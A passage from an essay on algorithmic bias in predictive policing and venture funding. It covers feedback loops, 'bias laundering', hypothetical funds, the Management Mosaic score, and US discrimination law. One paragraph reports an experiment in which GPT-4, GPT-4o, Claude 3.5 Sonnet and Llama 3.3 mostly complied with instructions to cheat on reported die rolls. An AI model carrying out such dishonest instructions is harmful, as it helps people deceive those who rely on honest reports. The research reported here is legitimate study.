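The trial is good evidence that this algorithm was no worse than the analysts it replaced. It can't show that either was fair. If both sent officers to the same over-policed streets, the arrests would look alike, and Brantingham and colleagues say that their data can't reveal whether the arrests were biased to begin with. The trial was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. It covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report, and crimes found on either kind of day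 went into the same police records. (PredPol's founders ran the study, as The Markup notes.)

The Markup and Gizmodo later obtained 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had left on an unsecured server, covering 38 American cities and counties. In 32 of the 38, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted neighbourhoods than of the whole jurisdiction. In Salisbury, Maryland, the median neighbourhood was about 26% Black, while the most-targeted ones averaged 51%.

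PredPol's chief executive replied that people in those neighbourhoods reported more crime. The investigation can't settle this, because it compared predictions with who lived in each neighbourhood, not with an independent measure of crime. It also found no strong link between predictions and arrests in the departments that released arrest data. A feedback loop requires officers to act on the predictions, and they may have ignored many of them. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, show that officers responded to less than 2% of the predictions, and The Markup's *Prediction* series later reported that fewer than 1% of the predictions there were right.

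Richardson and colleagues studied 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing systems while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the period of unlawful policing was available to the systems, and in Chicago that data went directly into one system. Secrecy prevented the researchers from measuring how the data affected the forecasts, so their study establishes that the risk is serious but not how large it is.

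Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive tools, 32 to make predictions about places and 11 to assess individuals. In the London borough of Lambeth, which one of these tools targeted from September 2020, police stopped and searched Black people at more than four times the White rate. Four in five of the searches led to no further action. But Amnesty's national figures for a later year give almost the same ratio (24.5 searches per 1,000 Black people and 5.9 per 1,000 White people), so the Lambeth figures show biased policing where a tool was in use, but not that the tool made it worse.

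### Use and bans in 2026

Predictive policing remains legal in Britain. Amnesty wants the government to ban it, while Liberty, in *Demand Limits on Police AI*, wants binding rules on data, independent testing and a right to challenge decisions. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, the Home Office promises an independent watchdog for current and future police technologies. Three weeks later, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee announced a wider investigation of police technology in *New inquiry* (2026).

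Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places. In the United States, Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020, but federal agencies now use other kinds of prediction. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a Border Patrol program that searches licence-plate records for suspicious driving patterns and flags cars for officers to stop.

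### When a funding model would run away

Ensign and colleagues expect the same loop in hiring and lending. It could also occur in investing, because a fund learns how a company does with its money only if it invests, just as officers find crime only where the program sends patrols. Whether a fund's model would develop a runaway loop depends on what it is trained to predict and on how many companies the fund can back.

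The danger is greatest for a model that learns from the fund's own funding decisions. In the example of 2,000 founders, past investors funded 100 of the 200 strong companies led by men and 50 of the 200 led by women, and a model with gender as an input then gave all 200 places to men. Suppose 2,000 similar founders apply the next year, the fund follows the model, and the developer retrains it on both years together. The model now scores a strong company at 300/400, or 75%, if a man leads it and 50/400, or 12.5%, if a woman does. The ratio of men's scores to women's has risen from 2:1 to 6:1, and after another year it reaches 10:1. Company failures don't correct this, because the label records only whether the fund invested.

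With 400 places, the fund would take every strong company, and retraining would bring the scores to 75% and 62.5%. The bias would shrink each year. A lottery weighted by score would keep the ratio at two to one on average, as in the urn example with equal crime. The bias is worst when a fund has few places and ranks strictly, as venture funds do.

A model trained on how funded companies perform behaves differently from the urn, because its data include failures. The urn has no record of patrols that found nothing. If it did, an analyst could divide 60 crimes by 600 patrols and 40 by 400, and see that the districts had the same number of crimes per patrol. A fund knows how many of its investments failed, so if it backs too many weak companies led by men, the scores of companies led by men will fall.

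The fund's results can't correct the model's estimates for companies the fund refuses. Suppose 20% of companies would succeed with investment, whoever leads them, but the model starts with estimates of 30% for those led by men and 15% for those led by women. The fund backs only men, and their results bring the first estimate down to 20%. That is still above 15%, so the fund never backs a woman and never learns that the model's estimate for women was too low. The gap between the estimates has narrowed, but the shortlist is still all men. That would change only if men's companies succeeded less than 15% of the time.

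This model's score for women's companies stays the same rather than falling further with each round of refusals. It would fall if the developer counted refused companies as failures. If 15 of the 100 women's companies in the records had succeeded and the fund then refused 100 more, the score would drop from 15% to 7.5%, although nobody had learned anything new about how women's companies perform.

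Ensign and colleagues' correction works because a draw from the urn always has some chance of sending the officer to either district. It would not help a fund that selects strictly by rank. If the fund reads only its top fifty pitches, the company ranked 212th has no chance of being chosen, so there is no result to reweight. The fund would have to back some lower-ranked companies on purpose, as the exploring model did with job applicants.

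Other investors can supply some of the missing evidence, as residents' calls do for the police. Other investors later backed many of the companies that Jang and Kaplan's Chicago fund had passed over. A single fund also contributes few of the funding rounds in a commercial database, so its choices would barely change a model trained on the whole market. That protection disappears if most investors share a stereotype or use similar models.

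Patrols and investment also affect later forecasts differently. In the Los Angeles trial, patrols that followed the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, which would tend to lower the next forecast. Investment, by contrast, helps a company succeed, which tends to raise the next forecast for companies like it.

Any correction at an investment fund will also be slow. Ensign and colleagues' simulation of PredPol retrained the program every day on the previous 180 days of records, but a fund that retrains every year and waits five years for results will choose five more groups of companies before it learns how the first one did.

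## What it means to launder bias, and who is wronged

When we say a model launders bias, we accuse someone of more than using a flawed tool, because laundered bias also goes unchallenged. It is less clear whether anyone has to intend this, and whether the founders who lose out have a complaint against anyone in particular.

### A comparison with dirty money

The phrase comes from a ten-minute talk that the programmer Maciej Ceglowski gave to social scientists in Berkeley in June 2016. Ceglowski (2016), in *Machine learning is like money laundering for bias*, complained that programmers want control without responsibility. People can accuse them of rigging an ordinary algorithm because somebody wrote its rules. He argued that machine learning lets programmers disclaim responsibility because it finds its own rules in data, and that it "gives the status quo the aura of logical inevitability".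 This could happen by accident, but Willison (2019) quotes a later remark in which Ceglowski described lending firms that knowingly blame an algorithm to escape rules that bind everyone else in their industry.

Ceglowski did not explain what laundering consists of. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe the financial original, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of a legal business so that all of it looks legal. For bias, the comparison suggests a definition with three conditions:

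1. A biased judgment shaped the result.
2. Some process removed the visible trace of that judgment.
3. An audience accepts the result as neutral.

When a partner turns down a woman because of her gender, a remark in an email or a pattern in that partner's decisions might reveal it. Training reduces thousands of decisions by hundreds of investors to a set of numbers, and nobody can point to the one that kept her from getting a meeting. Deleting gender from the inputs removes more of the evidence, even if other features carry the same information. Bias can also be laundered without training. A colleague can reword a prejudice as a worry about market size, and GPT corrected comments of that kind less readily than openly biased ones.

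Whether the third condition is met depends on who sees the score. A fund's limited partners may accept it as neutral while the engineer who built the model knows it isn't.

### Masking, mathwashing and the responsibility gap

The definition of laundering leaves out motive. This separates it from masking, which is the deliberate use of a model to conceal a discriminatory aim. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) discuss masking but think that discrimination through data mining is almost always unintentional. If they are right, most laundered bias involves no masking. In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas writes that when someone uses data mining to discriminate on purpose, the prejudice belongs to the user, not the technique. A partner could mask a preference with a formula written by hand, without any biased training data.

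*Always beware of mathwashing!* (2020) quotes a definition of mathwashing as the misconception that algorithms are neutral because they involve mathematics, which lets companies hide behind the algorithms. The data scientist Fred Benenson gave an interview about the term in 2016. Mathwashing requires only an audience that believes the algorithm is neutral, so a fund could mathwash a score calculated from founders' star signs, even if no biased judgment about women or Black founders went into it.

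Rubel and colleagues trace the idea of a responsibility gap to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody has enough control over some learning machines to be responsible for what they do. If that were true of investment models, using a model couldn't hide who was responsible, because nobody would be. Rubel and colleagues don't settle whether such gaps exist, but they point out that claiming one can be a way to dodge responsibility. In one of Matthias's examples, a toy that learns its way around a house knocks over a child. A manufacturer would be dodging responsibility if it had sold the toy without proper testing and then said that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the injury. A fund would be doing the same if it told a founder that nobody can know why the model ranked her company 212th. The fund may not understand the calculation, but it chose the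 vendor, the label and the cut-off.

### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues think that people in such cases launder their own agency. Their main example doesn't involve a computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish an unpopular subject and has the authority to do so, but doesn't want its supporters to be angry with her. She appoints a committee of people she knows will vote to abolish it, and when the supporters complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision.

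Applied to a fund, their definition of agency laundering has five conditions:

1. The fund is morally responsible for how it chooses companies.
2. It gives a model a causal part in the choice.
3. It presents the model, openly or by implication, as neutral, reliable or relevant.
4. This obscures how much of the choice was the fund's own doing.
5. As a result, the fund fails to account adequately for choices it is responsible for.

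The argument that this is wrong rests on Rubel and colleagues' view that being responsible for something means others can properly demand reasons from you for it. The head of department sends those demands to a committee that can't answer them, because it doesn't know why she appointed it. She has done wrong even if abolishing the subject was a good idea.

The first condition is easy to meet, even though an investor might think a private buyer of shares owes nothing to the people whose shares it doesn't buy. Rubel and colleagues include general duties that everyone has, such as the duty of people in commerce to bargain in good faith. A fund that invites founders to pitch and tells them how it will judge them has taken on at least that duty.

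Whether something counts as laundering depends mostly on the fourth and fifth conditions, as two cases about the taxi company Uber show. When the app tells drivers that they are close to their earnings goal, Uber openly encourages them to keep driving, which is not laundering. When the app predicts higher fares in an area, drivers go there, and their arrival can bring the fares back down. Uber then blamed the market. Investors can do something similar. If a model predicts that nobody else will fund a company, and funds that use it stay away for that reason, the prediction comes true partly because of them.

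Another of their cases resembles the problem of funding labels. Houston's school district dismissed teachers based on scores from a commercial program and defended the program as a reliable measure of students' progress. Even if it was, students' progress is a poor measure of how good a teacher is, so the teachers got a faulty explanation of why they had lost their jobs. A fund gives a founder the same kind of faulty explanation if it says her company is weak because an accurate model gave it a low score, when the model is accurate at predicting whom investors back.

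Rubel and colleagues say that their concept of agency laundering is broad enough to cover bias laundering. It covers many cases, but perhaps not all. Suppose a fund explains exactly how it chose its model, accepts responsibility for every ranking and answers founders' questions, but the model has a bias that nobody has found. The fund has not laundered its agency, because it has hidden nothing about its own role. The bias is still laundered, because people accept a biased judgment as neutral.

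### Three funds and one founder

Suppose three funds turn down the same founder, Nadia. Each sends her the same email, saying that the fund's objective, data-driven screening ranked other companies higher. Each fund's model shortlists women half as often as men with equally good companies.

Alder's partners would rather not back women and don't want to say so. They tried several vendors and bought the model that put the fewest women on its shortlist.

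Birch bought its model to save time. A year later, an analyst swapped the founders' genders in a few hundred old applications and showed the partners that the scores changed. They thanked her and kept using the model because returns were good.

Before using its model, Cedar tested it on old applications of similar quality from 400 men and 40 women. The model shortlisted 10% of each group, 40 men and four women, so Cedar started using it. The matching rates were bad luck. A model with a true rate of 5% for women will still shortlist at least four out of 40 about one time in seven.

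All three funds have laundered bias under the three-condition definition, provided that Nadia and the funds' own investors believe the email. Only Alder has masked anything. Alder has also laundered its agency, much as the head of department did, by choosing a model whose results it knew in advance. Birch did not choose its model for the bias, but its partners have known since the analyst's test that "objective" is false, and the email conceals their decision to keep using the model. Cedar believes what it wrote. If Nadia asked, it could tell her truthfully how it chose and tested the model, so the fifth condition fails.

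Rubel and colleagues leave open whether a person can launder agency by accident, though they think their definition allows it and that its moral importance needs more thought. The comparison with money suggests separating the laundering from the blame. If an employee secretly adds drug money to the till of a car wash, the car wash has cleaned the money, but few people would call its innocent owner a money launderer. In the same way, bias can go through a fund's model and come out looking neutral without anyone at the fund intending it, while the blame depends on what people there knew or should have known. Making intent part of the definition would excuse Birch, whose partners never wanted the bias but found it convenient to ignore.

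What a fund should have known depends partly on how hard it was to find out. Rubel and colleagues discuss Facebook, whose automated advertising system let advertisers target antisemites. They hold that a company is responsible for what it could reasonably have learned as well as for what it knew. By that standard, Cedar seems a little less innocent. A sample of 40 women was small, and Cedar could easily have run the test that Birch's analyst ran.

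### What each fund owes Nadia

None of the funds owes Nadia an investment, but if she asks, each owes her a true account of how it decided, including that a model ranked her company and that no partner read her pitch.

Alder also owes Nadia the real reason and a fresh decision by someone who doesn't share the partners' preference, which may be difficult to arrange at Alder. Even a correct technical explanation of her score would be no substitute, because the partners chose the model for its results. Birch owes a second look to Nadia and everyone else its model has screened out since the analyst's test, because Birch could have stopped from then on. Cedar doesn't owe her a second look until it discovers the bias. It then has to correct the model and reconsider the people the model turned away. If it carries on instead, it is in Birch's position.

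An account doesn't have to be personal, so funds can give one even if they use a model because they have too many companies to deal with individually. A fund could state on a public page which label it trained the model on, how it tested the model, how many women and ethnic minority founders were in the test, and what gaps it found. If Cedar had published such a page, a reader might have noticed that 40 women were too few.

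Some founders never applied to the fund that scores their companies and don't know that anyone considered them. Rubel and colleagues base responsibility on relationships between people, so these founders have a weaker claim to a personal reply than Nadia does. The bias can still harm them, and they could at least read a published account.

### Management Mosaic

On September 1, 2021, CB Insights, which sells data about private companies, launched Management Mosaic, an algorithm that scored startup teams out of 1,000 on their likelihood of a success such as a sale or a stock-market listing. The company said there had never been an objective, data-driven way to judge these teams (CB Insights, 2021). The listed inputs were past employers, when each person had joined them, what those companies achieved in that time, the university, the degree and subject, and "network quality", which was based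 on people the founder probably knew. The chief executive, Anand Sanwal, called the product a shortcut that would let clients deal with only the best startups.

The company said it had trained the model by analysing thousands of successful outcomes and the teams behind them, but it mentioned no failures. If the training data contained none, the model would have the same flaw as John Doerr's remark about white male nerds. According to Tech Brew's *An AI tool meant to reduce bias in investing could exacerbate it*, the successes included companies that had raised significant venture capital as well as those that had been sold or listed, so the success label partly recorded investors' choices.

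Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group, told Tech Brew that the approach was "extremely naive". Costanza-Chock saw four of the inputs (employers, university, level of education and network) as proxies for race, gender, disability and social class. Wilneida Negrón, co-founder of a think tank on responsible technology, feared that the score would reinforce existing biases under a pretence of being unbiased, and that investors would feel less responsible for checking their own selection. Negrón's worry is close to the definition of laundering, and it applies to the buyers of the score as much as to its maker.

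Sanwal replied that the training data contained no race or gender, so the algorithm "doesn't really care" about them. Leaving those fields out, an approach called fairness through unawareness, doesn't stop an algorithm from using proxies for them. He also said there was no evidence of bias in the results. But the company confirmed to Tech Brew that it had not done an audit or impact assessment and that no outsider had reviewed the tool, so there was little chance of finding any. The company did use Shapley values, a method that divides the credit for a score among its inputs. If a university stands in for ethnicity, the method will show that the university affected the score, but not that it was a proxy for ethnicity.

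Sanwal also expected the model to reflect changes in the make-up of founding teams. It could do so only if somebody else funded the new founders first, which would be less likely the more investors relied on the score.

His best argument was that investors who don't use a score rely on introductions, which come from a biased sample of people they already know, and that a score lets them see companies they would otherwise have missed. Cowgill's hiring experiment shows that a model trained on imperfect decisions can find good people whom recruiters would reject. CB Insights could have compared its scores with clients' existing deals to find out whether Management Mosaic did the same for women or Black founders, but it published no such comparison.

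The accusation of bias laundering remains unproven because nobody has shown that the scores were biased. Mathwashing is easier to establish, since the company called the score objective without testing whether it was. It's also possible that nobody will answer for the result. A fund can say that it relied on an objective score from a specialist, and the specialist can say that its clients make the decisions. Rubel and colleagues reject that kind of excuse in the Facebook case, where advertisers and users had also behaved badly. Other people's involvement doesn't reduce a party's duty to explain its own part in the outcome.

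The score still exists, but it has much less influence on the company's main product. CB Insights' white paper *Mosaic Score* gives "Management Strength" a weight of 5% in each company's overall score (elsewhere it says the weight can rise to 10%). Growth counts for 50% and financial strength for 40%. CB Insights still rates leaders on their experience, network and education, but at a weight of 5%, a company whose team unfairly lost 200 points for management would lose only 10 points overall.

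A bias could do more damage through the other parts. The financial component covers "funding dynamics", and a company that unfairly lost 200 points there would lose 80 overall. CB Insights says high scores don't simply reflect money already raised, partly because it ranks companies against their peers instead of using absolute amounts. But if investors gave a woman's company less than its peers, comparing it with those peers preserves the difference.

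The white paper describes a test in which CB Insights took the October 2023 scores of 150,500 companies and checked which were worth at least $1 billion two years later. Only 145 were, and 116 of those had scored in the top tenth. The AUC was 0.922, far above that of most models in this field. However, investors set a private company's valuation when they buy its shares, so the test mainly shows that the score predicts which companies investors will value highly. The white paper gives no results by founders' gender or ethnicity.

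The product's reach has grown, and CB Insights (2026) says it now covers more than 230,000 companies, over three quarters of all startups with venture funding. On its website, the company says that most evaluation of private companies still relies on "subjective pattern-matching" and promises to replace guesswork with clarity. In an undated blog post, it wrote that it wanted the score to underlie many decisions by investors, creditors and others, "sometimes invisibly", in which case a founder could hardly challenge the score because she wouldn't know anyone had used it.

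### If the forecast is accurate

Suppose a model predicts less success for women's companies, and they do succeed less often. American employment law is fairly tolerant of accurate predictions. Barocas and Selbst explain that an employer can justify a practice that predicts performance at work, even when the correlation behind it reflects old prejudice. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) describe discrimination as "rational" when group membership actually predicts what a firm wants to know. The firm may not realise that it is discriminating, because it sees only that the practice gets good results.

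One view is that an investor who chooses by an accurate forecast wrongs nobody, because founders have no right to other people's money. A fund's partners have promised their own investors to seek the best returns, which includes refusing companies with poor prospects. An angel investor, who uses personal savings, seems even freer to choose. Either would refuse men just as readily if the forecasts favored women, so nobody can complain of hostility toward women.

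Much of this is right, but an accurate forecast is not always the one an investor needs. In the earlier example, women's companies succeeded less often than men's only because investors had funded fewer of them. A model that gives Nadia a lower score for that reason is accurate if investors keep refusing women. But an investor deciding whether to fund her needs to know how her company would do with the money, and it would do as well as a man's.

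The view is harder to answer when the forecast accounts for funding and still predicts worse results for women's companies, perhaps because customers treat them worse. Nadia can object that the model bases its forecast for her on what happened to other women. The investor can reply that every forecast relies on what happened to similar people, including forecasts based on sector or work experience. To explain why gender is different, Nadia needs a theory of what makes discrimination wrong.

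The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect* (Sahlgren, 2020) applies this account to algorithms. On this account, people owe it to each other to treat one another as moral equals and autonomous individuals, and someone who discriminates may fail to give that standing its proper weight. This explains what is wrong with Alder even if its model turns out to be accurate, because the partners would have bought it either way. It also fits Birch, whose partners learned that founders were unfairly losing their chances and gave this no weight.

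It is less clear how the account applies to an investor who checks an accurate model carefully and shows no one disrespect. Sahlgren therefore also considers consequences, including the demeaning message a practice can convey and the stigma it can reinforce. But a practice can't convey a message to people who haven't noticed it, and Sahlgren accepts that, in limited cases, secret discrimination might be morally neutral on this account. This is awkward for a theory of laundering, because a fund that hides its bias better would then be less open to objection. Sahlgren replies that other principles, such as trust and accountability, require transparency. Nadia could then object to the secrecy, but still not to losing her place on the shortlist.

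Deborah Hellman argues that people have a moral reason, whatever their attitudes, not to compound an earlier injustice, meaning not to make its victim suffer further because of it. Suppose a fund ranks founders with an earlier exit first. An able woman who has no exit because investors unfairly refused her will lose again. The fund is right that an exit is good evidence of ability, but by relying on it, the fund adds to the harm the first refusal did.

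One objection to Hellman's argument is that almost every qualification reflects some earlier injustice. A hospital that refuses to hire an untrained surgeon may compound the wrong done by the schools that turned her away, but it should still refuse. Hellman can reply that compounding an injustice is only one reason against a decision, and that patients' safety outweighs it in this case. A fund must still decide how much weight to give that reason against its investors' returns. The argument also applies less directly to a 23-year-old starting her first company. If the model gives her a lower score because of how investors treated older women, she has a complaint, but the earlier injustice was done to someone else.

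On a harm-based account, discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gives extra weight to harm to those who are already badly off. Discrimination can be wrong on this account even if nobody shows disrespect or knows about the bias, so the account applies to Cedar and to secret discrimination. An unfair refusal also does more harm if every other investor uses the same score, so a vendor whose scores cover most venture-backed startups would have a stronger duty to test for bias than a single angel investor with a spreadsheet.

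However, we can't decide who should get the money by looking at harm alone. If a fund adds Nadia to its shortlist of fifty, another founder loses a place. Giving extra weight to the badly off won't always favour her, since she may be richer and better connected than the man she displaces.

Some wrongs also do no harm. Suppose Alder turns Nadia down and, a week later, another fund offers her the same money on better terms. The rejection has left her better off, so a theory based only on how she fares would imply that Alder did not wrong her. The wrong is easier to explain on Eidelson's account, because Alder's partners refused to consider her as an equal, whatever happened to her afterwards.

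## Whether an algorithm hides discrimination or exposes it

If models make bias look legitimate, people would object less to discrimination by a model than by a person, and investors would find it easier to discriminate through a model than in person. Psychologists have tested both predictions, though not on investors. Other researchers argue that a model makes discrimination easier to prove, because an investigator can examine a model far more closely than an investor's mind.

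### How people judge a biased algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight experiments about hiring. In most of them, participants read about a technology company where the screener of job applications had systematically rated women lower than men. Some participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and others that it was an algorithm.

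When 230 Americans rated the screener's objectivity from 0 to 100, the algorithm averaged 51 and the specialist 25, although both had done the same thing. This supports the premise that people see a model's score as more neutral than a person's judgment. In another experiment with 770 people, outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. Five more experiments, some about race or age, found the same pattern.

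People seem to be angrier at the specialist than at the algorithm because they suspect the specialist of prejudice. Once Bigman and colleagues accounted for how much prejudice participants saw in the screener, the gap in outrage disappeared. It also disappeared when participants read that a company known for treating women badly had written the algorithm. An algorithm from a company run by women caused the least outrage, although it was just as biased. Knowing about AI doesn't seem to narrow the gap. Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, the gap was widest for those who said they knew most about AI.

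A company may still face outrage when the algorithm it uses discriminates. In one experiment, participants rated their outrage at a company's hiring practices before and after they learned of the discrimination. Ratings rose from 23.6 to 64.5 if the company used an algorithm and from 11.4 to 60.2 if it used a specialist. The final ratings were not significantly different. When other participants compared two such companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60).

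In the last experiment, 225 men rated the company's liability for intentional discrimination at 49 when an algorithm was responsible and 67 when a specialist was. The lower rating may be reasonable, because participants were judging intent and an algorithm has none. But a jury that reasoned this way could let off a fund whose partners chose a biased model on purpose.

Other experiments conflict with these. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,252 people thought algorithms were more motivated by sexism than humans who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, but the conference abstract gives too little detail to explain the difference. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public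 bodies just as responsible for an algorithm's discrimination as for an employee's. They held those bodies less responsible when an outside company had built the algorithm, which matters because many funds buy their scores from vendors.

Telling people where a model's bias comes from may not help. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) describes an experiment with 716 people in which explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions did not change participants' views.

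The evidence that people see algorithms as more neutral is stronger than the evidence that they excuse the organisations using them. Bigman and colleagues also told every participant that the screener had discriminated, whereas Nadia, the founder in the previous section whom three funds turned down, received only an email about data-driven screening. The experiments measure how people react to bias once it has been exposed, not whether using a model makes exposure less likely.

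### Letting a machine do the cheating

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who delegate a task to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. Two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, had almost the same results.

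| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll in person | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of training data | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without asking for it explicitly. Setting the dial is like a partner telling an engineer to find whatever makes money, and choosing the training data is like choosing which past deals a model learns from. A partner who wanted fewer women on the shortlist could get that result either way without mentioning women.

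But the participants knew roughly what the machine would do, and they gained from it directly. Most investors who ask a model to maximise returns are not asking it to discriminate, so the experiments are better evidence about deliberate masking than about unintended bias. They also involved only a few cents and no victim of discrimination. Participants took advantage of deniability when they had it, but they didn't seek it out. In the second experiment, where they could choose whether to delegate, about half did so whichever method they were offered, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people.

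In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. They asked for cheating about a quarter of the time, and no more often from a machine than from a person. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, while many of the human assistants refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. These language models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often, but a conventional scoring model can't refuse. A partner who wants to exclude women may be able to do it with a model, without relying on junior staff who would have to go along with it and might later testify.

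### Why a model is easier to question than a partner

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A person accused of it may lie about why they preferred one candidate to another, or may not know. But an investigator can find out exactly which outcome a model was trained to predict, which information it received and which past cases it learned from. People chose all three, and the investigator can ask whether each choice was reasonable.

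Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from a model's code what it will do. But a discrimination case needs an explanation of why one group did worse, and an investigator can look for one by running the model on different inputs. If a fund's model ranks a woman's company 212th, the investigator can change only the founder's name, to a man's, and run the model again to see whether the rank changes.

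A fund can test its model for bias by entering the same pitch twice and changing only the founder's name. This wouldn't work on a partner, who would recognise the pitch the second time. Gornall and Strebulaev had to send nearly 80,000 emails to test investors in general, but a similar test of one fund's model could take an afternoon. If the fund keeps a good log of when partners overrule the model, it can also see which founders they accepted or rejected against the model's recommendation.

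These advantages depend on policy. Kleinberg and colleagues say organisations should be required to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make them all available for examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

### Whether a private fund meets the conditions

An algorithm can help expose discrimination only if someone has kept the records. For a fund, these would include the training data, the version of the model, each application as the model received it, the score, the cut-off and any human override. A private fund generally has no duty to founders to keep them. If the fund buys scores from a vendor, the vendor holds the training data. If the fund uses a language model over the internet, the developer may withdraw that version within a year or two, and then nobody can repeat the decision.

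An investigator also needs access to the evidence. A founder who sued a fund would face the same difficulty as Derek Mobley in his case against Workday, because the defendant holds that evidence, and she would have less help from the law than a job applicant. A fund's own investors could get access more easily. A pension fund, for example, could refuse to invest unless it received the results of an audit, or it could send its own auditor.

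The investigator must know real applicants' gender and ethnicity to compare how they fared, and few application forms ask for either. A fund that has never collected this information can still test for bias by changing the name on a pitch.

A model therefore makes bias much easier for the fund to find, and easier for anyone the fund gives access to the model, but Nadia gains little. The fund also has a reason not to test for bias, since a test that finds it creates a document showing that the partners knew, as the analyst's test did at Birch.

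### What US law forbids an investor to do

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected trait, and disparate impact, using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. A disparate impact claim would usually be more useful to founders challenging a model because it doesn't require proof of intent. Employment law allows such claims, but founders seeking investment aren't applying for jobs.

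The federal law most likely to apply to an equity investor is Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866. It gives everyone the same right to make contracts that White citizens have, and an investment is a contract. It covers race, including ancestry and ethnic background, but not gender. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that it forbids only intentional discrimination, and in 2020 that a plaintiff must show that race changed the outcome.

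Suppose the three funds' models were biased against Nadia's ethnicity instead of her gender. Alder's partners chose their model because it excluded people like her, so she would have a strong claim against Alder if she could prove their motive. Cedar would probably win because it knew nothing of the bias. Birch's case is harder to predict, because it kept a model it knew was biased, and a court might or might not treat that as intent. If a fund's software had found her company online and rejected it before she applied, she would probably have no claim, because she had not tried to make a contract.

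No general federal statute forbids investors from turning down a company because a woman leads it, but state law can. California, for example, bars businesses from refusing to contract with people in the state because of their sex or race, although its courts, too, generally require proof of intent.

Credit law is broader, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers sex as well as race, and loans to businesses as well as to consumers, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Act applies to lenders that fund startups, but buying shares isn't lending. Convertible notes may be an exception. Many startups raise their first money through these notes, which begin as loans, so a founder's lawyer could argue that the Act applies.

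### The retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact, the kind of claim that best fits unintended bias in a model. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it wherever they legally could. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders, published *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 21 and adopts the position that the Act does not allow disparate impact claims. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using such claims and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. That approach might catch Alder if its partners had put their reasons in an email, but it would miss Cedar.

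The rule may not last. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 to overturn the changes. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Neither the rule nor the suits change much for equity funds, because credit law hardly applied to them even before the rule.

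Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule, which might one day apply to investors because the state's discrimination statute also covers refusals to do business with someone. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule. State AI laws have mostly focused on decisions other than investments. The Connecticut provision mentioned earlier applies to employers. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which legislators postponed before it took effect, was aimed at decisions on things such as jobs, housing and "financial or lending" services. That phrase doesn't clearly include buying shares in a startup.

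### California's reporting law

California passed a law in 2023 that would make venture funds report who they invest in. Phillips, Rosenblum and colleagues (2026) explain in *California Diversity Reporting Law for Venture Capital Funds Pushed to 2027* that the law can apply to funds outside the state if they market to even one Californian investor. Each year, a fund would have to offer a voluntary survey to the founders of the companies it had just financed. The survey asks about gender, race, ethnicity, disability, sexual orientation and military service, and the state would publish each fund's combined results. A fund that failed to report could face penalties of up to $5,000 a day.

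There are no results yet because the state's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI) suspended the law on March 17, 2026, two weeks before the first reports were due. DFPI's later *Invitation for Comments on Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) listed 32 questions for the public, with answers due by July 17. Several concerned basic definitions, such as what counts as an early-stage company. The formal rulemaking should take about another year, so the first reports will come in 2027 at the earliest.

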